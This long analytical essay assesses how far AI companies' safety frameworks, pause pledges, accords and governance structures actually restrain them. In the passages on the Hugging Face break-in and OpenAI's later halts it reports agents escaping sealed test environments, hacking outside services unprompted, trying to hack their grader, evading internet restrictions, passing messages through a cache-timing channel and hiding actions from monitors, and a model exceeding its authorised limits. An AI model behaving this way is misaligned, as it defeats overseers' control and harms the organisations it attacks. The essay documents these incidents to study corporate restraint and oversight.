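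Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance (who decides and who checks), where the best practices combined would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Most of the companies documented no executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Appointing a risk officer doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, so difficulty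 alone can't explain the low governance scores.

The wording of the frameworks makes it hard to judge whether companies keep them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider pausing can keep its promise without ever pausing. Stelling and colleagues think that this discretion may be sensible while the science is uncertain, but that it leaves outsiders little to check before a danger appears.

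Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. Unlike a fixed threshold, a relative one loosens when a rival becomes careless, so the most careless company can lower the standard for everyone else without the others breaking any rule. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards collectively over time.

Their scores measure documents, not conduct, so a company with a vague framework might still behave well. But a vague framework gives competitors very little to rely on, even if the company is sincere.

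### How the companies grade

The *AI Safety Index* covers conduct as well as documents. Seven researchers and policy experts graded the nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the published grades are averages. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. The table gives the overall grades from the Summer 2026 edition and the grades for two of the six areas.

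| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

No company got better than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's. Meta's overall grade rose from the previous edition, in winter 2025, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

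The reviewers' comments are more informative than the grades about whether anyone could enforce a promise to stop. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model, so its thresholds had no practical effect. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers recommended removing that power. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

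The Future of Life Institute campaigns for slower AI development, so it is not a neutral party. Two of the 37 indicators in its Index are whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, but two indicators can't account for the failing grades. The Index and SaferAI both rank Anthropic's framework first. This agreement offers only limited support for SaferAI's ranking, because both divide the subject into the same four parts (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk) and so share much of their view of what a good framework contains.

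According to the Index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their policies in different ways, which affects how much of each promise is left.

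### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic rebuilt the rest of the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

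The old pledge depended only on Anthropic's own safeguards. Whether it pauses now also depends on its competitors' progress, which it doesn't control and can't fully observe.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If a careful company stops while its rivals carry on, a rival still builds the dangerous model, perhaps a few months later and with less care. The careful company meanwhile loses revenue that could have paid for safety research, and some of its influence over the rest of the industry. Perhaps no company would keep an unconditional pledge under real pressure, in which case a narrower, more honest one is an improvement.

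The Index's reviewers accused the four companies of "moving goalposts" and thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They recommended that Anthropic reverse what they called its walk-back and restore the pause commitment.

*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that a pledge to pause only with a significant lead adds little to what self-interest would produce, because leaders in the paper's model take more care as their lead grows, even without having promised anything. The pledge also doesn't apply in a close race, when the danger is greatest. Amodei says leads between American developers are short, so the pledge's condition may seldom be met.

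Anthropic still showed restraint after weakening its promise, by postponing its next pretraining run. But that decision gives competitors less indication than the old pledge did of what the company will do next time. Rivals have little reason to trust a policy that a company can rewrite alone, shortly before the policy would start to constrain it.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that, under this version, the company would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced it with a rule allowing it to release a model with "High" capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions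 of dollars in damage. Even so, both rules allow a company to release a dangerous model if it has made the model safe enough to use.

The clause on rivals changed more. According to Fortune's summary, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is narrower in some ways. It lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires of itself only after rigorously confirming that another developer has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

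Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI's scored 80, and a rival released an equally capable model whose safeguards scored 20. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could lower its own to any level above 20. Developers who had all adopted this clause could not start a downward spiral among themselves, because each could lower its safeguards only in response to a developer whose safeguards were already weaker. But a single developer outside the group could start one, and several leading developers have no framework at all.

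The reasoning behind the clause also fits deliberate misuse better than accidents. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, a second model with somewhat weaker protection may add little to the danger. But when OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, the danger came from OpenAI's own models and how it contained them. A rival's carelessness would not have made those agents any safer, and two badly contained models are roughly twice as likely to cause an accident as one. The clause covers safeguards for a capability area as a whole, so whether OpenAI accounts for this difference depends on how strictly it applies the condition about overall risk.

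OpenAI applies all of these tests itself. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards, the framework requires it to announce the change publicly, but no outside body has to agree beforehand.

In the framework, OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" if a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI self-improvement. For cybersecurity, the threshold includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The promise doesn't depend on a rival or regulator acting first. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself judges whether they would. A separate passage requires the company to have sufficient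 safeguards in place during development, and its leaders again make the final decision.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. Eleven days later, it disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at this threshold, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was by then preparing another version of the framework.

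This is the best evidence so far that a promise to pause can influence a company, but the promise's effect is hard to separate from other causes. The attack on Hugging Face had just embarrassed OpenAI and given it strong reasons to improve security, although the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack. OpenAI paused only part of its development, while the framework called for a halt to further development of the model. OpenAI was also rewriting its rules just as they first applied. It may well have had to, since the old framework didn't specify the safeguards for a Critical model, but a company that rewrites a rule under those conditions also decides how much the rule will restrict it.

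Companies have also begun to make conditional promises about slowing AI development. According to the Future of Life Institute, in the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a pause. All three attached the condition that several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time, on identical terms that everyone could verify.

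Such promises could help in a coordination game, where each company does best by doing what the others do. But the proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Until companies settle those points, no one can tell whether the conditions have been met, and each company can keep supporting a pause without having to start one.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

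A promise to pause costs a company nothing until a dangerous model appears, but in July 2023 OpenAI made a different promise that should have cost it money immediately. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and it created a team to do that research.

The two leaders of that team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received close to the promised share of computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may have left the company on bad terms. But if OpenAI had meant to keep its original pledge, it probably wouldn't have dissolved the team that was supposed to use the computing power.

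OpenAI's pledge covered the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, so if the company spread the commitment evenly, it had to devote 5% of that amount to alignment research each year. Its total computing power has grown enormously since, and what seemed a huge commitment in 2023 would be a small part of its current total. OpenAI could therefore have met the pledge through other safety research by now, or could still do so before the four years end in 2027. To check, outsiders would need to know both the original total and how much computing power OpenAI has since used for safety research, which makes the pledge almost as hard to verify as vaguer ones, even though it looked unusually precise.

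### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. The accord came after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The companies' main promises concern their own internal controls.

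The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to make sure they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that these controls work and fix any problems, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is also to assess them. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

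Wang and colleagues had recommended three improvements on the 2023 commitments, and these improvements make a fair test of the Accord. They wanted commitments to be precise about the goal and what would count as evidence, to be tailored to each company that signs, and to let the public check the results.

The Accord is somewhat more precise than its predecessor. Its promise about hacking is the clearest, because a company whose model breaks into someone else's computers has plainly failed to prevent it, and the victim has every reason to report it. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would now put their developer in breach of that promise, at least on a strict reading. Elsewhere the Accord uses phrases such as "robust internal controls", which a company can interpret as it likes. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that some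 commentators have questioned how clear and strict the controls are.

The companies agreed to deadlines later. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a White House statement that the companies had committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date. They did not agree to a schedule like this in 2023. Outsiders can check whether a company has announced an auditor by the end of the year, though they may not see what the auditor finds.

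The Accord also suits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did. Almost all of them train frontier models, whereas some of the companies that promised to guard model weights in 2023 hardly develop models. But the Accord has fewer signatories. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the Accord, and no foreign developer has signed it. If restraint under the Accord became expensive, the signatories could point to competitors who hadn't signed it.

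The Accord only partly fixes the lack of public checking. External auditors are an improvement on 2023, when the companies and the White House set up no way to monitor what anyone did. However, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the companies have not promised to publish the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor and, within limits that the signatories will set together, what the auditor tests. A score like the one Wang and colleagues calculated would still depend largely on what companies chose to reveal.

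Some companies have opened themselves to outsiders in other ways. Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced that it will also allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators see daily practice and can notice things that a company would leave out of a report. The Accord does not require companies to admit them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops.

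The Seoul commitments tried to settle how dangerous a model must be before a company stops training it or keeps it from the public, but the Accord's signatories set no such level. Under the Accord, an auditor who finds a serious problem reports it, and the board's committee makes sure the company deals with it. A company could therefore follow all four steps and still build a model that it would once have promised to pause.

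## When have AI companies held back, and why?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI the same year.

The letter called for a pause that included all the main developers and that outsiders could verify, but it offered no way to arrange one, so a company that stopped training would have stopped alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause would also have achieved little, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research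 into how models behave, but a weaker one about computer security, which engineers can improve without a dangerous model to study. Weak security played a large part in the trouble of 2026.

### A model for selected customers

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and early access gave these organisations time to repair their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Amodei says Anthropic held the model back from February to June, about four months, and that the company probably lost much of its lead as a result. This is the only public estimate of what Anthropic gave up by waiting. Anthropic kept selling its other models throughout.

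### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, could attack computer systems, in an environment it had meant to seal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the agents used Artifactory, a tool for storing software, as an improvised message board, and later reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Fortune, they also hacked four other services. Nobody had asked them to attack these targets. METR later counted about 1,200 agents, of which roughly 700 joined the attack. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance.

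OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier. On-call staff noticed warning signs but decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping one test would have cost very little, so lost revenue is a poor explanation for the decision. The staff seem to have misjudged how serious the signs were, though pressure to finish work quickly may have made that mistake more likely.

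OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August.

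OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and customers could still use its products. It delayed the release of Astra, a model that might have crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, but the first selected customers received it on 3 September.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. It did estimate that the automated monitors that now check what models do during training and testing use about 20% as much computing power as the work they check, or about a sixth of the combined total. An 11-day halt takes away 3% of a year. Over a year, monitoring may therefore take up more of OpenAI's capacity than a short pause does, although the overhead varies widely from one kind of work to another.

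OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot conclusively rule it out within 30 minutes. In July, the test continued unless someone decided to stop it.

There were other halts that summer. OpenAI paused its own employees' access to a model it had trained to work alone for long periods, according to the company's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. It restored access after strengthening the safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, and reported at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

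### Agreement among rivals

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

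*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the responses over the next nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed early that afternoon that companies needed to pace the frontier. In the evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

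A shared accident can bring rivals' estimates of the danger closer together, which makes a slowdown easier to sustain. The agreement of 12 September is consistent with that, but a public agreement is easy to make, and the four men did not decide how much to slow down. Amodei also wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know that the statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control.

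Altman answered part of this challenge within days. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports his view that companies need neither a new law nor an exemption from competition law to begin. He said pacing meant accepting slower progress than OpenAI could achieve, but not stopping. OpenAI had started writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run it expected to make a model much more capable.

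### Eleven days without frontier training

OpenAI next stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a model got around a restriction on internet access. The company had by then cut its frontier models off from the internet during training and given them a stored copy of part of the web instead. The model used a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses, to reach the internet.

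During an 11-day halt to RL training and internal use of its frontier models, OpenAI assigned teams of its own agents to break out of the research environment. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that they escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to contain them. They also passed messages to each other by changing what a processor held in its short-term memory and timing how long the data took to load. OpenAI fixed many of the flaws and resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

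OpenAI gave the date of the restart on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement. A rival that relied on the announcement would have learned of the restart three weeks late. In the pacing models, a delay like this makes a slowdown harder to sustain because each company has to guess whether the other is still holding back.

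The repairs were probably incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

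OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, according to press reports, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what OpenAI had authorised it to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives Astra as an example of a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI kept releasing other models. Astra's absence may explain part of the company's revenue shortfall that autumn, but nobody outside OpenAI can separate that effect from the effect of GPT-6.2's weak debut.

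NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". The company added that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

### What the rivals did meanwhile

On 30 September, the day before OpenAI restarted its training, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, and initially restricted who could use it. Limited access can reduce misuse, but it also suits a company with too few chips to serve everyone, and the restriction alone doesn't show which reason mattered more. Google began releasing several Gemini 4 models in mid-October, about a month after Hassabis endorsed a slower pace.

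Hassabis's endorsement had no visible effect on what Google sold that autumn. Google did not necessarily break its word, because Hassabis had approved of a direction without promising to delay any model, and Google could release models it had already trained and still slow down the next ones.

METR measured a speed-up at Anthropic in the same months as OpenAI's halts, so OpenAI was giving up research time while at least one close rival was speeding up.

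OpenAI responded by asking for shared safety standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its argument that they are essential to keep more cautious developers from falling behind. OpenAI also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The figures are commercially sensitive because they would give rivals some idea of how fast OpenAI is moving, and rivals don't have to publish theirs.

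Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want competition to continue. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. A slowdown that left one company far ahead would concentrate power in that company, even if it made the company more careful.

### Holding back before anything goes wrong

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January at the earliest, but continued its smaller research projects and its sales. The trigger was different from that of OpenAI's halts. Lotz reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. The same is true of the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors.

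The contrast with OpenAI is only partial. Anthropic had already had security failures, and Amodei's case for slowing down rested partly on the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic acted before this model caused any harm, but after an accident had shown the whole industry what could happen. The limited release of Mythos is a better example of restraint without a prior accident, because it came three months before the attack.

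An accident makes restraint easier to justify inside a company. Staff can see what failed, and the company has its own reasons to prevent a repeat, including embarrassment and possible lawsuits. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each could bring a claim. After an accident, the company also knows it can restart once engineers have repaired the fault and tested the repair. A company that holds back before an accident has no known fault to repair, so it must decide how much evidence of safety is enough while its competitors keep working.

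Restraint over dangers that have not yet materialised has so far lasted longer than restraint over those that have. OpenAI's two halts with known dates lasted two weeks and 11 days. Anthropic withheld Mythos for about four months and postponed pretraining by at least six weeks. OpenAI still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among its held-back models seven weeks after the first reports that it had shelved the release. This doesn't show that companies care more about dangers that have not yet materialised, because most of the longer delays concern finished models, and a developer can continue its research while withholding a model from customers but not while halting training.

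### An upper bound on the cost of six weeks

Neither company has published the cost of its delays. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost Anthropic about $4 billion of revenue in one quarter if growth continued at 45% a quarter and depended entirely on new models. Slower growth would make the loss smaller, but it would recur in every later quarter if the company never made up the lost time. Suppose that revenue grows by a constant rate g each quarter, and that a six-week delay in training (6/13 of a quarter) delays the next release by as much. Each later quarter then loses a share of its revenue equal to

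1 − 1/(1 + g)^(6/13).

The table shows the loss at three growth rates, starting from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and assuming the delay affects revenue from the next quarter onwards.

| Growth per quarter | Share of revenue lost | Loss in the first quarter | Loss over four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15.8% | $3.8 billion | $29 billion |
| 20% | 8.1% | $1.6 billion | $8.7 billion |
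| 10% | 4.3% | $0.8 billion | $3.7 billion |

For a given growth rate, the percentages are upper bounds, because some growth doesn't depend on new models. The loss could exceed them only if customers leave for a rival and stay there. The dollar amounts are less certain, because the postponed model would not have reached customers for months, and by then the company may be much larger or growing more slowly. Lost revenue is also greater than lost profit, because a company that serves fewer requests can use its chips for something else.

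The range is wide because a delay costs the most when a company is growing fastest. If capabilities and sales both accelerate, waiting will cost a company the most money when safety researchers most need it to wait.

### Conscience or strategy

Critics suspect the companies had other reasons to slow down. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, raises the possibility that the slowdown is a "strategic retreat". It suggests that a pause could put off strict laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A pause would also give overstretched companies time to earn back what they had spent, and a convenient public explanation if their models had stopped improving.

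The last suggestion fits the evidence badly. METR found that progress inside Anthropic was speeding up, and OpenAI's agents were causing trouble because they were so capable. A pause also doesn't save much money, since the companies must keep paying for computing power they have already ordered. A pause could help a company that is short of chips, because hardware reserved for training can serve paying customers instead. Anthropic's delay may have helped it this way, but outsiders don't know how it used the chips.

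Fear of regulation is a more plausible motive, at least for the September statements. Berkowitz notes that they came 51 days before the midterm elections, as members of Congress were discovering that voters might reward a crackdown. He thinks publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid rules written on someone else's terms. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI thereby gave up or postponed raising a large sum of money, though a company with disappointing sales has other reasons to wait.

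The charge of shutting out competitors applies more to the rules companies ask for than to their delays. A company that delays alone doesn't hinder its rivals and gives them time to catch up. Even Amodei's legal proposals fit the charge only partly. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, whereas a company that wanted protection from regulators would normally ask for the opposite.

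Weak safeguards are enough to explain OpenAI's two halts. The company could not keep its agents inside the test environment, and more training would have risked more break-ins. Even an owner who cared only about profit might have stopped for 11 days. The halts show that OpenAI will accept a delay to fix a failure that has already hurt it, but they show little about what it would do solely for the public's benefit.

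Conscience is the hardest motive to test. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Neither company has faced that choice. The best evidence of conscience would be a costly decision that no accident, regulator or customer had forced. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos for four months comes closest, though the company could expect some benefit to its reputation.

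The mix of motives matters because each one affects when a company will stop holding back. A company that stops because its safeguards are weak will restart when it fixes them, as OpenAI did on 1 October. One that fears action by Congress can relax when Congress loses interest, and one that lacks chips will speed up when it gets them. Only a company that cares about the danger itself has a reason to keep waiting once the other reasons are gone.

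### Does a careful leader slow the race?

Amodei thinks a careful company can change what its competitors find profitable. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company adopts good practices and succeeds commercially, which pushes others to adopt them too. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can copy the safety techniques the company publishes. Responsible practices attract talented staff, so companies that lack them lose recruits. Published analyses of the risks help the public and governments oversee the whole industry.

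Amodei's main evidence is that rivals take an interest in a practice after recruits cite it when turning them down. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says a few such refusals are almost always enough. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The recruiting effect is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or say how many companies adopted them, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it.

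thezvi, the pen name of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points to another weakness in the evidence. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic needs to fit its culture, and may therefore mention a safety practice that had little to do with the decision. Other companies would then get a false impression of how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

The larger objection from thezvi is that Anthropic runs two races at once. To influence others as a leader, it has to build extremely capable models, which pushes competitors to build theirs faster. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the race to the top works better for the company in front, but that being in front speeds up the whole field. He also says that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and thezvi asks why Anthropic should then accept the downsides of leading. If even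 the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, as thezvi believes, the world gets somewhat safer practices but less time to find methods that would work.

Amodei's answer depends on what would happen without Anthropic. If other companies would have advanced almost as fast, Anthropic adds little speed and some care. If its models made rivals hurry, it could do more harm than good. *Racing to the Precipice* gives some reason to worry about this, because an additional strong team usually makes a race closer and the winner less careful. Amodei also thinks that good choices can make the risks very small, but thezvi disagrees and sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how Anthropic would find out in time if he were wrong.

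The practices that rivals have copied so far don't settle the dispute. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which supports Amodei's theory, but evaluators don't necessarily slow down a training run. A competitor adopting the 14-day wait would be stronger evidence, because the wait takes up research time and doesn't improve any product.

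## Can shareholders, boards and staff make a company give up profit?

A chief executive who wants to keep holding back AI needs the support of the board, and directors need the support of whoever elects them. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI designed unusual legal structures so that the companies could put safety ahead of profit. Staff have some power too, because the companies can't build models without them.

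### What directors owe

Directors of an American company owe two main duties to the company and its shareholders. They must inform themselves properly before they decide, and they must act in the company's interest instead of their own. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that meets both standards. An ordinary board may therefore delay a dangerous model if it honestly believes that an accident would cost the company more than the delay.

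The law is stricter when someone offers to buy the company. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider more than shareholders' financial interests. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's board must balance those interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors a much better legal defence if they turn down a high offer from a buyer they distrust.

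But Delaware law, which governs both companies, doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. Courts accept almost any balance that informed directors with no personal stake could reasonably choose. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, at least $2 million worth if that is less. When Anthropic was private and valued at $965 billion, 2% of it was worth about $19 billion. Now that it is listed, shareholders need only $2 million worth, which is about 24,100 shares at the $83 investors paid in the listing, so many more people can sue. Members of the public still can't, however much the company's decisions affect them, and most shareholders who do will want more profit.

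### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees, who own no Anthropic stock. It holds a single "Class T" share, which carries votes but no right to profits. The trustees can only elect and remove directors, who in turn can dismiss the chief executive or order the company to delay a model.

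According to La Nación, the trust alone fills three of the board's seven seats, and other shareholders fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

If the three directors chosen by the trust want to withhold a profitable model and the three chosen by shareholders want to sell it, the seventh director decides. The trust can't put someone in that seat against the founders' wishes, so it can count on only three votes, one short of a majority. But neither side alone can remove the seventh director, which could make that person the most independent member of the board.

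The founders' veto depends on an exemption that the trust makes possible. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

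The founders can also overrule the trust if employees join them, according to thezvi. Employees vote on certain special matters through a separate class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so the staff with the most votes have given up some of their own financial stake in the company. Some check on the trustees is reasonable, since they can make mistakes and nobody elects them. But founders who wanted to speed up AI development could use it to override the trustees' objections.

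The trustees' expertise also matters, because trustees who can't judge the technical evidence must rely on advisers or on the managers they are supposed to check. Before the listing, Kingston, a business ethics professor, wrote in an online forum that the trust was down to three members: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. Its two experts on AI safety had left. thezvi thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

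### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million of them for $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Before the sale, it gave its seven founders a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, so public investors can't outvote them on those matters. A majority of the founders decides how to use the share.

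Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says these changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, The Irish Times, 2026). Glenn Davis, who represents pension funds at the Council of Institutional Investors, thinks the founders are ultimately "accountable to themselves".

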